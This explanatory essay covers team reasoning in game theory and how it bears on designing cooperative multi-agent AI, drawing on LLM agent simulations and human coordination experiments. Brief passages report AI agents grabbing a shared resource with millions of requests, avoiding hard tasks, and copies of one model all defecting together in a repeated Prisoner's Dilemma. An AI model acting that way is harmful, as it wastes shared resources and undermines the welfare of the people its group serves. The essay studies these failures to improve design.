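# Team-level objectives for cooperative multi-agent AI: can groups of learning agents be designed to pursue shared welfare?

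## What are the games and learning agents in question?

A multi-agent AI system is a set of AI agents acting in one environment, where each agent's actions affect the others' results. Each agent can pursue its own goal, or a designer can give them all a team-level objective, which is a goal for the group, such as the total value of the work they finish together. Economists and philosophers have studied the human counterpart, *team reasoning*, since the 1990s. A person who reasons this way works out which combination of actions is best for the group and then does her part in it. According to Gold, in *Team Reasoning*, Robert Sugden and Michael Bacharach developed the theory separately, prompted by games in which many people make a seemingly rational choice that ordinary game theory cannot explain.

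The question has since become practical for people who run AI agents. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) simulates a group of four to sixteen researchers who share one overnight budget of tokens, the small pieces of text by which providers measure a language model's work. Each researcher gives a queue of jobs to their own agent. The agent acts for that researcher, its *principal*, and learns from them how much their jobs matter. The budget never covers all the jobs. In one four-person scenario, the jobs need 288 million output tokens and the budget is 100 million. The agents can start, shrink and cancel jobs and message each other, but nobody sets a goal for them as a group.

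The score for a night is the value of the finished jobs as a share of the best achievable total. Teams of Claude Opus 5 agents reached 30% and teams of Claude Sonnet 5 agents 12%. A single agent serving all the researchers, which the paper calls a coordinator, reached 64% and 32% with the same models. The share of Sonnet 5 agents that ever acted fell from 66% in teams of four to 10% in teams of sixteen, though the team sizes used different scenarios, so size may not account for the whole drop. Besides serving all the researchers, the coordinator has the advantage of receiving every researcher's request, while a team member starts with only one. But scattered information cannot fully explain the teams' lower scores, because Claude teams in the four- and eight-person scenarios overtook the coordinator when Paliskara and colleagues added a team lead with no jobs of its own and told it to rank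 jobs by value.

A common goal does not guarantee coordination either. *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* by Carlini describes 16 copies of Anthropic's Claude model working together to write a compiler, a program that turns source code into something a machine can run. A simple locking rule kept two agents from taking the same task, and this worked well while there were hundreds of separate failing tests to fix. But compiling the Linux kernel is one large task, and every agent hit the same bug, fixed it, and overwrote the others' changes.

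Can the designer of such a group give it a goal of its own, and will the members, each choosing separately, reach that goal?

### Three small games

Game theory provides models simple enough to show where a group goes wrong. A game lists the players, the actions each can take, and each player's *payoff* for every combination of actions, which is a number for how good that outcome is for that player. A *strategy* is a player's full plan for choosing actions. In a game played once, it is an action or a set of probabilities over actions. Each game below has two players with the same two actions, and the Prisoner's Dilemma appears in two versions.

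| Game | Both take the first action | One takes the first action, the other the second | Both take the second action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hi-Lo (high / low) | 2, 2 | 0, 0 | 1, 1 |
| Stag Hunt (hunt / forage) | 2, 2 | −2 for the hunter, 1 for the forager | 1, 1 |
| Prisoner's Dilemma (cooperate / defect) | 3, 3 | 0 for the cooperator, 4 for the defector | 1, 1 |
| Prisoner's Dilemma with milder defection | 3, 3 | 0 for the cooperator, 4 for the defector | 2.5, 2.5 |

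In Hi-Lo the players get 2 each if both pick high, 1 each if both pick low, and nothing if they fail to match. A *Nash equilibrium* is a set of choices, one for each player, from which no player gains by changing her own choice alone. Both high is a Nash equilibrium. So is both low, because a player who switches to high by herself drops from 1 to 0. (There is also an equilibrium in which each player picks high one time in three. It earns them 2/3 on average, which is worse than matching on either action.)

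The outcome in which both players pick high is *Pareto optimal*, meaning that no other outcome is better for one player without being worse for another. It is also *payoff-dominant*, meaning that every player prefers it to every other equilibrium. Yet a game theorist can recommend high only to a player who already expects her partner to pick it, even though it seems obvious that both should.

AI agents face situations of this kind. *Can LLM Agents Coordinate Without Negotiation?* (2026) puts several agents on a grid with obstacles and as many goals as there are agents. Each agent has to reach a different goal, and the team aims to keep down the time until the last one arrives. When two agents pick the same goal, the paper treats this as a small game in which both receive the same payoff. Their interests don't conflict, so they only need to arrive at the same solution independently.

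The Stag Hunt adds the risk of cooperating alone. Two players can hunt a stag together for a payoff of 2 each, but a player who hunts while the other forages gets −2. Foraging yields 1 whatever the other player does. Hunting together and foraging together are both Nash equilibria, and hunting together is payoff-dominant. If *p* is the chance that the partner hunts, the expected payoff from hunting is 2*p* − 2(1 − *p*), or 4*p* − 2, which exceeds 1 only when *p* is above 3/4. At even odds, hunting has an expected payoff of 0, so foraging is the better choice.

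In a symmetric game with two actions, the *risk-dominant* equilibrium is the one in which both agents play the best reply to a partner who is equally likely to take either action. In the Stag Hunt that reply is foraging, so payoff dominance and risk dominance select different equilibria. They select the same one in Hi-Lo, where high has an expected payoff of 1 against such a partner and low has 1/2. High remains the better choice as long as the partner plays it more than a third of the time. These thresholds matter for learning agents because they help to determine each equilibrium's *basin of attraction*, the set of starting points from which learning leads to that equilibrium.

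Agents at Cursor, a company that makes a coding tool, may have faced something like a Stag Hunt. In *Scaling long-running autonomous coding*, Lin reports that agents of equal status on one software project avoided difficult tasks and made small, safe changes, and that no agent took on a hard problem from end to end. This resembles a Stag Hunt because an ambitious change to shared code is worth little if everyone else's changes clash with it, but the match is loose because Lin did not measure payoffs.

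In the Prisoner's Dilemma, expecting the partner to cooperate no longer gives a player a reason to cooperate. If the partner cooperates, a player gets 4 by defecting and 3 by cooperating, and if the partner defects, the player gets 1 by defecting and 0 by cooperating. Defecting is therefore a *dominant strategy*, meaning it is better whatever the partner does, and mutual defection is the only Nash equilibrium. Mutual defection is also the only one of the four outcomes that is not Pareto optimal, since both players would get 3 instead of 1 if they both cooperated. The outcomes where only one player defects are Pareto optimal because any change would hurt the player who gets 4. Pareto optimality is therefore a rather weak standard for a good group result.

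The Prisoner's Dilemma is the smallest example of a *social dilemma*, in which each agent gains by not cooperating, even though all do better if all cooperate. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes an experiment that looks like a larger social dilemma. Agents had to get jobs through a system with limited capacity and had no other way to coordinate, so they set up programs that checked for an opening 30 times a second. In one run, the agents made 2.4 million job requests, and the system accepted 117.

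The milder version in the last row of the table raises the payoff for mutual defection from 1 to 2.5. Defection still dominates, and both players still prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection. But each player now gains only 0.5 from mutual cooperation instead of 2, and a player who cooperates with a defector gives up 2.5 instead of 1. The worst outcome for the pair also changes from mutual defection to exactly one player cooperating. Mutual defection now totals 5 instead of 2, while the total when only one player cooperates is still 4.

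### Agents that learn from reward and agents that take instructions

The players in these games can be programs that learn. In reinforcement learning, an agent improves by trial and error. At each step it observes its situation, takes an action and receives a *reward*, a number the designer has assigned to what happened. Its *policy* is the rule for choosing its next action based on what it has observed, often by giving each possible action a probability. Training adjusts the policy so that actions followed by high reward become more likely. The aim is to maximize the sum of rewards over time, usually with later rewards discounted. With a discount factor of 0.9, a reward of 1 that arrives two steps later counts for 0.81.

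*Multi-agent reinforcement learning* trains several agents in this way in one environment, where each affects the others' results. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (Garrido-Merchán, 2026) matches terms from game theory to terms from this field. A payoff is the reward for a one-step episode, and a strategy is a policy. A game with a common payoff is a team with a *shared reward*, which is the same training signal for every agent. Mechanism design in economics, which means writing rules that give players the right incentives, corresponds to reward design.

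Suppose two learners play Hi-Lo repeatedly, each starting out equally likely to play high or low. At first, playing high earns each of them 1 on average and playing low earns 1/2, so training makes both more likely to play high, which raises what high earns for the partner. This feedback is helpful here, but in general it means that each agent's learning changes the problem the other has to solve. Engineers often use single-agent methods anyway and treat the other agents as part of the environment. Garrido-Merchán points out that this is correct only while the other agents' behavior stays fixed, which it doesn't when they are all learning.

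Coordination can still be difficult when agents share a reward. A central planner who picks every agent's action can treat the team as a single decision-maker with more options. Separate learners have a harder time whenever several joint plans are equally good. For example, two robots that meet in a corridor can both keep left or both keep right, but knowing the best achievable reward doesn't let either robot predict which plan the other will follow.

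To build a *language-model agent*, a developer first pretrains a model to predict text, using a vast body of writing, and then trains it further to follow instructions. Whoever deploys the agent gives it a goal, largely in words, and tools for acting over many steps. *Language Model Teams as Distributed Systems* (2026) defines a team of such agents as one that coordinates by dividing up tasks, specialising in roles and communicating. Lin concluded that the prompts mattered more than the models or the software around them. Epoch AI's *Why future AI agents will be trained to work together* (2025) observed that many multi-agent set-ups relied on elaborate prompts, and predicted that training for teamwork would take over.

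The games model reinforcement learners more exactly than language-model agents. A reinforcement learner's reward is defined as its payoff in the game. A researcher can write payoffs into a language model's prompt, but the model's choices may reflect behavior learned in earlier training instead of those payoffs.

The equilibrium calculations above assume that players choose independently, but Anthropic found that agents running on the same model tend to do the same thing in the same situation. When 30 of them started on a project together, 18 created a branch (a separate line of work on the code) with the same name. This similarity should help in Hi-Lo, where the players only need to match, but it hurts when agents have to divide up work, as Carlini saw with the Linux kernel. It also does not guarantee cooperation, since in a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, Anthropic's agents all settled on one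 strategy and all defected at the same time.

### Three places to intervene

A designer who wants the group to do well can change the reward each agent trains on, how each agent reasons about the group, or the rules under which the agents interact.

In reinforcement learning, the natural place to start is by changing the agents' rewards. In *Cooperative AI*, Larson presents work with two colleagues in which agents belong to predefined teams and have reward functions modified to match. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, a designer could set each player's reward to the sum of both payoffs. Against a cooperator, defecting would then yield 4 and cooperating 6, which would remove the temptation to defect. The sum is one choice of *welfare function*, a rule that turns all members' payoffs into a single ranking of outcomes for the group.

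This remedy cannot help in Hi-Lo, because the players' payoffs are already identical. A designer can still change how the agents reason, so that each one asks which pair of actions is best for both and plays its part, instead of guessing its partner's choice. With language-model agents, a designer can try to do this through instructions. In another simulation by Paliskara and colleagues, four agents had to get repairs into a shared codebase before a deadline. Opus 5 agents delivered 81% of the achievable value on their own, and about 97% once they knew the release manager's order of priority, though the second figure rests on few runs.

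Rules determine which agents may communicate with each other, what each may do, and in what order. Larson classes rules as institutions, the social infrastructure that supports communication and commitment. When Paliskara and colleagues had agents place group orders and bookings, an agent would often check out before a companion's request had reached it. The researchers reran failed episodes with checkout blocked until the agent had read its messages. Opus 5 teams then honoured the request 73.1% of the time, compared with 45.5% in reruns without the block.

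One fix can combine a rule with a way of reasoning. In the token-budget simulation, team leads were instructed to get the most value out of the whole night. Some leads held the only tools for changing jobs, while others could only advise. Teams with either kind of lead did better than leaderless teams at every team size, so the gain did not depend on taking control away from the other agents.

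## How does reasoning as a team differ from reasoning alone?

Almost everyone who plays Hi-Lo picks high. Standard game theory has no argument that concludes players should pick high, but team reasoning provides one.

### Why best replies are not enough

Suppose Ann and Bob play Hi-Lo once, without talking. Both are rational in the game theorist's sense, meaning each maximizes their own expected payoff given what they believe about the other. Their rationality and the payoffs are *common knowledge*. A fact is common knowledge if everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on without end.

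Ann should pick high if she thinks Bob is likely enough to pick high. Bob is rational too, so he will pick high if he thinks Ann is likely enough to do so. To predict him, Ann must therefore work out what he expects from her, which depends on what he thinks she expects from him. This reasoning never settles what Bob will do, so Ann can conclude only that she should pick high if he will pick high and low if he will pick low. Gold and Sugden (2007) point out in *Theories of Team Agency* that the formal theory gives no way to conclude that both should pick high *because* both prefer that outcome, though this seems obvious.

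Perfect reasoners can't break the circle by assigning probabilities to each other's actions. Suppose Ann has no idea what Bob will do, so she treats his two actions as equally likely and concludes that high is the better choice. Gold and Colman (2018), in *Team Reasoning and the Rational Choice of Payoff-Dominant Outcomes in Games*, explain that if this argument is sound, Bob can make it too. He will then pick high for certain, which contradicts the even odds Ann started from. Players with limited powers of reasoning may well think this way and choose high, but it would be strange if only imperfect reasoners could solve such an easy game.

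The game theorists John Harsanyi and Reinhard Selten simply added a principle that rational players choose the payoff-dominant equilibrium. They regarded this as a stopgap, and Harsanyi later dropped it because of an argument by Robert Aumann about the Stag Hunt. In Aumann's version, two hunters get 9 each and two foragers get 7 each. If only one player hunts, the hunter gets 0 and the forager 8. A player who plans to forage still wants her partner to hunt, since she then gets 8 instead of 7. She would promise to hunt whatever she planned to do, so her partner learns nothing from the promise. (In the earlier version of the game, a forager gets 1 either way and has no such motive to mislead.)

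Caring about each other does not help Ann and Bob either. Gold and Colman let each player put a weight λ on their own payoff and 1 − λ on their partner's. In Hi-Lo the two payoffs are always equal, so when both players get 2, Ann's new payoff is 2λ + 2(1 − λ), which is 2 whatever λ is. The table therefore stays the same, and both equilibria remain. A dislike of inequality has no effect, because the payoffs are never unequal. A wish to repay kindness does not remove the low equilibrium, because when both pick low, each is already doing the best they can for the other, given the other's choice.

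In the Stag Hunt, altruism lowers how likely a partner must be to hunt before hunting is the better choice. If both players weigh their own and their partner's payoffs equally, the threshold falls from 3/4 to 3/8. But both players foraging is still an equilibrium.

One can always change the payoffs of Hi-Lo so that high is the better choice. If each player gets 1 when both pick high and 0 otherwise, high is never worse than low and sometimes better. But the game is then no longer Hi-Lo, and the same method would make any choice look rational. A designer who rewards agents this way must first work out the best combination of actions, which is the reasoning the team was supposed to do.

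### Asking what "we" should do

Instead of trying to predict Bob, a team reasoner starts from what the two of them should do. Gold and Sugden write this out as a schema, an argument with explicit premises and a conclusion. Let *S* be a group, *U* a measure of how well the group achieves its aim, and *A* a combination of actions, one for each member. For a single member, the schema runs roughly like this:

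1. I belong to *S*.
2. It is common knowledge in *S* that every member identifies with *S*.
3. It is common knowledge in *S* that every member wants *U* to be as high as possible.
4. It is common knowledge in *S* that *A* gives a higher *U* than any other combination.

Conclusion: I should take my own action in *A*.

To *identify* with a group means to think of it as a single agent with a single objective. In Hi-Lo, a natural choice for the objective *U* is the payoff that both players receive. Both players picking high is then the only combination that maximizes *U*, so Ann should pick high. This conclusion doesn't depend on Bob picking high, so Ann avoids the circular reasoning. She can still be confident that Bob will pick high, because he can reason the same way from the same premises.

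The premises are hard to satisfy. If Ann doesn't know whether Bob identifies with the pair, the second premise fails and she can't conclude anything. The fourth fails when two combinations tie for best, as they do for the two robots that meet in a corridor. Gold and Sugden leave open what a team reasoner should do in that case.

They also point out that when *S* has just one member, the schema describes ordinary individual reasoning. On their view, team reasoning is therefore just as valid as individual reasoning. This creates a puzzle in the Prisoner's Dilemma, where the two kinds of reasoning lead to opposite choices. Suppose *U* is the players' average payoff, which is one possible goal among several. In the first version of the game, *U* is 3 if both players cooperate, 2 if only one does, and 1 if neither does. A team reasoner concludes that she should cooperate, while a player who reasons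 alone concludes that she should defect.

Gold and Sugden reply that the two sets of premises are inconsistent. In one, Ann is an agent with her own objective, and in the other she is part of an agent that includes Bob. She may feel drawn to both, but she can't reason from both at once.

Many game theorists reject the argument for cooperating in a Prisoner's Dilemma played once, which Ken Binmore has called "a wrong analysis of the wrong game". He takes payoffs to reflect everything that governs a player's choices, including any concern for others, so a player who prefers to cooperate is not in a Prisoner's Dilemma. Gold and Sugden can accept most of this, but they read the payoffs as what each player wants *if she takes herself to be a separate agent*. The payoffs don't specify whether she sees herself that way.

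Their reply is persuasive for people, who can see themselves either way. It less clearly applies to a reinforcement learner, whose designer has defined its payoff as the reward it receives. The change of agent can still be needed when each player's payoff is replaced with the average, because in some Prisoner's Dilemmas, including the milder one, this produces a game with two equilibria, much like Hi-Lo.

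### What if the partner is not a team reasoner?

It is often unrealistic to assume common knowledge that everyone identifies with the group. Bacharach and Sugden disagree about what a team reasoner should do without this common knowledge, partly because they disagree about how a person comes to think as "we".

Bacharach considered this a matter of psychology. A player sees a game through a *frame*, the set of concepts she uses to think about it, and she can team reason only if "we" is among them. He compared the Prisoner's Dilemma to the drawing that looks like either a duck or a rabbit. A player may see a problem for "us" if she notices that both would gain by cooperating, or two opponents if she is struck instead by the thought that her partner could double-cross her.

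A player doesn't choose how she sees the situation, although other people can influence it. Bacharach's example is the question "Would you like to dance?", which puts a joint activity into the other person's mind. A player who identifies with the group adopts its goal and does her part for it, even if some other members do not.

Sugden makes team reasoning a choice. Gold and Sugden compare it to ratifying a treaty that comes into force only when enough countries have joined. A country that ratifies commits itself, but it doesn't have to act until enough others have ratified. Similarly, a player who endorses what Sugden calls mutually assured team reasoning acts on it only if she has reason to believe that the other members identify with the group, accept the same objective and endorse the same way of reasoning. Public promises or long experience of people helping each other could give her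 that assurance. But she isn't obliged to reason as a team, even if she is certain that everyone else will do their part.

Gold (2014), in *Team Reasoning, Framing and Cooperation*, finds that Sugden and Bacharach differ over two steps: from noticing a group to identifying with it, and from identifying with it to reasoning as a team. Sugden treats both steps as decisions, while Bacharach treats them as psychological processes. Sugden wants to explain cooperation that benefits everyone involved, so his team reasoner does not risk cooperating alone. Bacharach also wanted to explain why members of nationalist movements are ready to die for the cause.

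An agent built on Bacharach's theory would work for the group whether or not the others did, while one built on Sugden's would first look for evidence about its partners. The second agent is harder to exploit, but two such agents that lack evidence about each other will not act as a team even in Hi-Lo, where neither could exploit the other.

Sugden later loosened the theory in another respect by allowing a team to follow a convention that isn't the best available, provided that every member gets more than she could guarantee herself alone. In Hi-Lo, a player can guarantee herself an average of 2/3 by picking high one time in three. If both players pick low, each gets 1, so that convention qualifies. Gold and Colman set this version aside because it no longer singles out high.

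### How sure does a team reasoner have to be?

Bacharach's own answer to uncertainty was *circumspect team reasoning*. Each player thinks as "we" with probability *w*, independently of what the other player does. Otherwise she reasons alone, and in the Prisoner's Dilemma she defects. Team reasoners know *w* but can't control what players who reason alone do, so they look for the best *protocol*, a plan that assigns each player an action to take if she turns out to be a team reasoner.

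Take the first Prisoner's Dilemma, with average payoff as the goal and a protocol on which both players cooperate:

- With probability *w*², both are team reasoners. Both cooperate, and the average payoff is 3.
- With probability 2*w*(1 − *w*), only one is. She gets 0 and her partner gets 4, for an average of 2.
- With probability (1 − *w*)², neither is. Both defect, and the average is 1.

The expected average is 3*w*² + 4*w*(1 − *w*) + (1 − *w*)², which simplifies to 1 + 2*w*. If the protocol is to defect, the average is 1 for certain. Cooperating is therefore better for any *w* above 0, even if the partner will almost certainly defect. (A protocol on which only one named player cooperates gives 1 + *w*, which is never better than 1 + 2*w*.)

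In the milder Prisoner's Dilemma, the expected average from cooperating becomes 2.5 − *w* + 1.5*w*², compared with 2.5 from defecting. Cooperating is better only if *w* exceeds 2/3. When *w* is 1/2, trying to cooperate lowers the expected average to 2.375.

The results differ because a lone cooperator raises the pair's average in the first game and lowers it in the second.

These averages don't show that team reasoners do worse than players who reason alone. A team reasoner who cooperates gets 3 if her partner is also a team reasoner and 0 otherwise, so she expects 3*w*. In the milder game, at the threshold of 2/3, she expects 2, while a player who reasons alone expects 3.5. She expects more than the 2.5 she would get from mutual defection only if *w* is above 5/6. In the first game, *w* has to be above 1/3. Below those levels, she expects to do worse than if nobody had tried to cooperate,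 which is what Sugden wants to rule out.

The same calculation for the Stag Hunt gives a different result. If team reasoners hunt and players who reason alone forage, the average payoff is 1 − 3*w* + 4*w*², which is better than the 1 that everyone gets by foraging only when *w* is above 3/4. A player who reasons alone also needs the chance that her partner will hunt to be above 3/4, because a forager gets 1 whatever her partner does, so a failed hunt hurts only the hunter. Team reasoning therefore doesn't make anyone more willing to take the risk here. It does give the player a way to estimate the odds, since the chance that her partner hunts is now the chance that her partner thinks as "we".

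But she still has to know *w*. Bacharach supposed that a player who comes to see a problem as one for "us" also gets some sense of how likely others are to see it that way. That is a large assumption, especially near a threshold, where a small error in *w* reverses what she should do.

### Can it be rational to think as "we"?

In making the case for team reasoning, Bacharach and Sugden both argue only that a player should do her part if she identifies with a group. The philosopher Susan Hurley thought that a theory of rational choice should also help people decide which unit of agency to join. She argued that an individual can recognize that a group she belongs to could bring about outcomes she prefers to anything she could achieve by acting as an individual.

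Suppose Ann follows this advice in the Prisoner's Dilemma and judges the outcomes by her own goals. She would rather have both players think as "we" than neither, since she would get 3 instead of 1. But she would do best if only Bob thought that way, because she would then get 4. If Bob reasons alone, she does worse by thinking as "we" than by reasoning alone too. Her decision about whether to think as "we" is therefore another Prisoner's Dilemma.

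Gold and Colman raise a more basic difficulty. Once groups can be agents, it is unclear why the individual's goals should decide the matter. The fact that individuals make the choices doesn't seem to settle it. Economists who study temptation often model a person as a series of momentary selves who each make their own choices, and most people don't conclude that the momentary self's preferences are the ones that count.

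Ann could instead judge the outcomes from a neutral standpoint, such as everyone's total welfare, as in Donald Regan's *cooperative utilitarianism*. It requires each person to cooperate with whoever else is cooperating, to produce the best consequences given how the non-cooperators behave. This gives clear advice, but only to people who already have moral goals.

Game theorists study instrumental rationality, which concerns how to achieve the goals one has. Goals belong to an agent, so Ann has to know whether the agent is "I" or "we" before she can reason about how to achieve them. Gold and Colman think that probably no purely instrumental argument can overcome this obstacle.

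David Gauthier, who had long defended cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma as instrumentally rational, came close to team reasoning in 2013. According to Gold, he proposed that rational players follow a single set of directives, which must lead to an efficient outcome and share the gains of cooperation fairly. He could justify these directives as moral because they would be acceptable in a society that exists for mutual benefit, but he conceded that he had not connected this morality to rational choice. The philosopher Elizabeth Anderson acknowledged a similar gap in her view that morality requires people to identify with a community that includes everyone.

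In *Why Should We Team Reason?* (2018), Browne argues that people can often get the benefits of coordination and cooperation without becoming team members, and that they will often do better as individuals. Browne also argues that, more generally, the conditions that would make team reasoning rational for a member make it unnecessary to become one. This could happen in Hi-Lo, where team reasoning works only if Ann knows that Bob identifies with the pair. If she knows this, she can expect him to pick high, which already makes high her best reply as an individual.

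This is a good objection to the claim that every player has to team reason. It is weaker against team reasoning as an explanation of why people pick high, because Ann's confidence in Bob still depends on his being a team reasoner. If both relied on best replies, each player's choice would again depend on what they expected the other to do. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, by contrast, an individual reasoner who knows that Bob will cooperate still has no reason to cooperate, because she gets 4 by defecting. Mutual cooperation there requires something like team membership, which Ann has no selfish reason to take up.

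Someone who designs a whole group of agents can avoid much of this dispute, because the designer already has a goal for the group and can try to build agents that serve it. The problem returns when the agents have different principals. For example, a researcher who shares a token budget with colleagues may want her colleagues' agents to reason as a team while her own agent puts her jobs first.

### Other ways to reach the same outcome

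The psychologist Nick Chater and his colleagues have proposed *virtual bargaining*, which replaces the group's goal with an imagined negotiation. Each player asks what they would all agree to do if they could talk, and if the answer is obvious, they do it without talking. In Hi-Lo, each player wants the best outcome for herself, so they would agree on high.

Chater (2015) lists two differences between virtual bargaining and standard team reasoning. First, the imagined agreement explains how the members' wills combine into a team will. Second, the players need no goodwill, trust or shared objectives, so even sworn enemies can bargain. The second difference would suit AI agents with different principals. Chater (2023), in *How could we make a social robot?*, applies virtual bargaining to building AI systems that can collaborate.

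Gold and Colman object that no bargain has taken place. They quote the legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin, who said of imaginary social contracts that a hypothetical contract "is no contract at all". Ann can work out what she and Bob would have agreed to, but this doesn't give her rational grounds to expect him to stick to it. The problem is worse in the Prisoner's Dilemma, where each player would gain by breaking even a real agreement unless someone could enforce it.

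A *Kantian equilibrium*, an idea associated with the economist John Roemer, requires less knowledge of the partner. Istrate (2020), in *Game-Theoretic Models of Moral and Other-Regarding Agents*, explains that in a symmetric game a Kantian player compares actions by supposing that everybody takes the same one. In Hi-Lo she compares a payoff of 2 with 1 and picks high. In the first Prisoner's Dilemma she compares 3 with 1 and cooperates. She doesn't need common knowledge or an estimate of *w*, but this also leaves her with no protection against a partner who reasons differently. Critics call this kind of reasoning magical thinking, because Ann's choice does not cause Bob's.

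Douglas Hofstadter arrived at the same rule by a different argument, which he called superrationality. He argued that if a problem has one rational answer, everyone who reasons correctly will find it. The argument looks stronger for copies of one program than for two people, since identical copies in identical situations may well act alike. Most decision theorists still hold that a player should not cooperate merely because her choice is evidence of what her partner will do. Copies that act alike may also all defect, as Anthropic's agents did.

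Kantian reasoning works poorly when agents need to do different things. In Hofstadter's Platonia Dilemma, twenty people can each send in their name, and a sender wins a prize only if nobody else sends theirs. Nobody wins if they all send their names or if none of them do. The best common plan is for each person to send their name with probability 1/20, which produces a winner about 38% of the time. A team that could give the job to one member would win every time. Carlini's compiler-writing agents similarly needed to divide up work.

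Istrate also proves that finding the best common random plan is computationally hard, even in symmetric games with two players. Ties are another problem, because four players choosing at random among three equally good actions all match only one time in 27. Team reasoners face ties too, but their plan can at least assign different actions to different members. This fits Istrate's conclusion that every Kantian equilibrium is also a team-reasoning equilibrium, but not vice versa.

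A *program equilibrium* addresses the problem of trust by letting the players inspect each other's reasoning. Each player submits a computer program that reads the other player's program and then acts. Suppose both submit a program that cooperates if the other program is identical to it and otherwise defects. Both then get 3 in the first Prisoner's Dilemma. If one player submits a different program, the other player's program defects and the first player gets at most 1, so neither gains by switching.

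Individual best replies are enough to support cooperation here, and the players get the assurance that Sugden's team reasoner looks for. But two programs that always defect are also in equilibrium, so the players still have to settle on the better pair. Testing for identical code is fragile too, because a trivial difference between two cooperative programs makes both defect.

Istrate uses programs to extend Kantian reasoning to games in which the players disagree about which outcome is best. In one example, two players want to choose the same action, but they get 2 and 3 if both choose the first action, and 3 and 2 if both choose the second. Both run a program in which each player flips a coin and shares the result. They take the first action if the coins differ and the second if they match, so each gets 2.5 on average. Istrate finds no clear way to extend this approach to games in general,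 and suspects that no practical version of Kantian equilibrium would cover them all.

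## Do people reason as a team, and could the habit last?

Team reasoning is partly a claim about how people think, so it should be testable. The Prisoner's Dilemma seems like the natural first test, because a team reasoner can cooperate in it, while a player who reasons alone should always defect. Noichl and Marx (2023) report in *Simulation of Group Agency* that more than 40% of players cooperate even when they play only once.

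Even if people who feel part of a group cooperate more, that doesn't show why they do. Gold points out that people who identify with a group also tend to like its members more and to expect more cooperation from them. A player who likes her partner may cooperate for the partner's sake, and a player who expects cooperation may want to return it.

Coordination games avoid most of this difficulty. In Hi-Lo, both players always get the same payoff, so altruism doesn't change which outcomes they prefer. The experimenter can also be fairly confident that players rank the outcomes by the money they receive, and nobody disputes what the group should aim for.

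It is hard to use Hi-Lo to measure whether a sense of being a group makes people choose high more often, because almost everyone chooses high already. In the experiments reported in *Explaining Focal Points* (Bardsley, Mehta and colleagues, 2010), 54 of the 56 players did so.

### A rival explanation

*Cognitive hierarchy theory* explains coordination without assuming that people think in terms of "we". In this theory, people reason individually but differ in how far they think ahead. A level-0 player chooses at random. A level-1 player assumes that everyone else is level-0 and plays the best reply to that, and a level-2 player plays the best reply to level-1 players. The levels could continue indefinitely, but researchers usually assume that most people are at level 1 or 2.

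In Hi-Lo, high is the best reply to a random partner, so a level-1 player picks it. A level-2 player expects this and picks high too. The argument fails for perfect reasoners, but it works for these players because each thinks the others reason less far than she does.

Both theories therefore predict what almost everyone does in Hi-Lo, and experimenters have needed harder games to separate them.

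Bacharach and Guerra tried to draw people towards the low-paying option. In such an experiment, the experimenter might name the two options after flowers, with "rose" as the low-paying one, and tell players that most people chose rose in earlier experiments. If enough players then choose rose, the experimenter can test whether making them feel like a group brings them back to the high-paying option. Gold describes their results as modest support for team reasoning, from a small pilot.

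Bardsley and colleagues added more options instead. In one of their games, two players each pick one of four options and get nothing unless they match. Matching on A, B or C pays 10 each, and matching on D pays 9 each. The players could tell the options apart only by their payoffs. A level-1 player expects 2.5 from A, B or C and 2.25 from D, so she never picks D, and neither does a level-2 player.

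Three outcomes tie for best for a team reasoner, the case Gold and Sugden left open. Bardsley and colleagues assumed that a team reasoner would allow for the risk of a mismatch. If both players pick at random among A, B and C, they match a third of the time and get 3.33 each on average. If both pick D, they get 9 each for certain, so D is better for the pair.

The researchers found strong support for team reasoning in their Amsterdam experiment, but their Nottingham experiment supported cognitive hierarchy theory instead. They suspect that other tasks in the same sessions affected how people chose. The Amsterdam tasks involved picking the odd one out, and D is the odd one out. The Nottingham tasks gave people more scope to pick favourites, which may have drawn them to the 10s. If so, the Amsterdam result is weaker evidence for team reasoning than it looks, since a person could pick D out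 of habit without thinking about the group.

### Slices of a pie

Faillo, Smerilli and Sugden (2013) made the payoffs unequal. Each player saw a pie cut into three slices and tried to pick the same slice as her partner. Two slices were either identical or mirror images, so only the remaining slice stood out. The researchers interpreted team reasoning as predicting that players would choose this slice in all 11 games. The table shows six of these games, taken from a review by Karpus and Gold.

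| Payoffs for matching on one of the two similar slices | Payoffs for matching on the odd slice | Share of people who chose the odd slice |
|---|---|---|
| 10, 10 or 10, 10 | 11, 11 | 96% |
| 9, 11 or 11, 9 | 10, 10 | 86% |
| 9, 10 or 10, 9 | 9, 9 | 74% |
| 10, 10 or 10, 10 | 11, 9 | 30% |
| 10, 10 or 10, 10 | 9, 9 | 18% |
| 9, 10 or 10, 9 | 9, 8 | 4% |

The 74% is hard to explain with cognitive hierarchy theory. In that game a level-1 player chooses the slice that pays her 10 and a level-2 player chooses the one that pays her partner 10, so neither would pick the odd slice. The 18% is equally hard to explain with team reasoning, because that game is very similar to the one with options A to D, yet few people took the safe 9.

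The odd slice was the most common choice in seven of the 11 games. According to Karpus and Gold, cognitive hierarchy theory can explain the other four games and three of those seven, so it and team reasoning each account for seven. How closely the players' interests align doesn't explain the pattern either, since they align perfectly in both the game with a share of 96% and the one with a share of 18%.

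Faillo and colleagues suggest two ways to revise the theory. People may not see themselves as a group when the odd slice is worse for both, or they may want what is best for the group but overlook the risk of a mismatch.

Karpus and Gold suggest another reading, in which the team first keeps only the outcomes with the most mutual benefit (roughly, those in which the worse-off player does best) and then looks for one that stands out. This fits ten of the 11 games, but Karpus and Gold applied it after the results were in. It would also rule out D in the four-option game, so the people in Amsterdam who chose D would become evidence against team reasoning.

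### Larger games and later tests

Colman, Pulford and Rose (2008) used five games in which the best outcome for the pair is not a Nash equilibrium. In one, the pair can get 8 each, but the only equilibrium gives them 6 each. A player whose partner aims for the 8s can get 9 by choosing differently. In four of the games, slightly more than half of the participants made the choice that was best for the pair, and in the other, 86% did.

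These games resemble the Prisoner's Dilemma, so altruism could again explain some of the choices. Sugden suggested that a mix of 50% team reasoners, 40% level-1 players and 10% random choosers would produce results like these. In the game just described, level-1 players don't aim for the 8s, so about 53% of people in this mix would choose them, close to the observed share. On this reading, the experiment supports both theories, each for a different part of the population.

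*Explaining strategic coordination* (Colman, Pulford and Lawrence, 2014) tested the theories against each other in 12 games with three or four options per player. Level-1 reasoning predicted the choices best, and team reasoning had some success. But people spread their choices over most of the options, and Karpus and Gold think the games may have been so complicated that some people chose at random.

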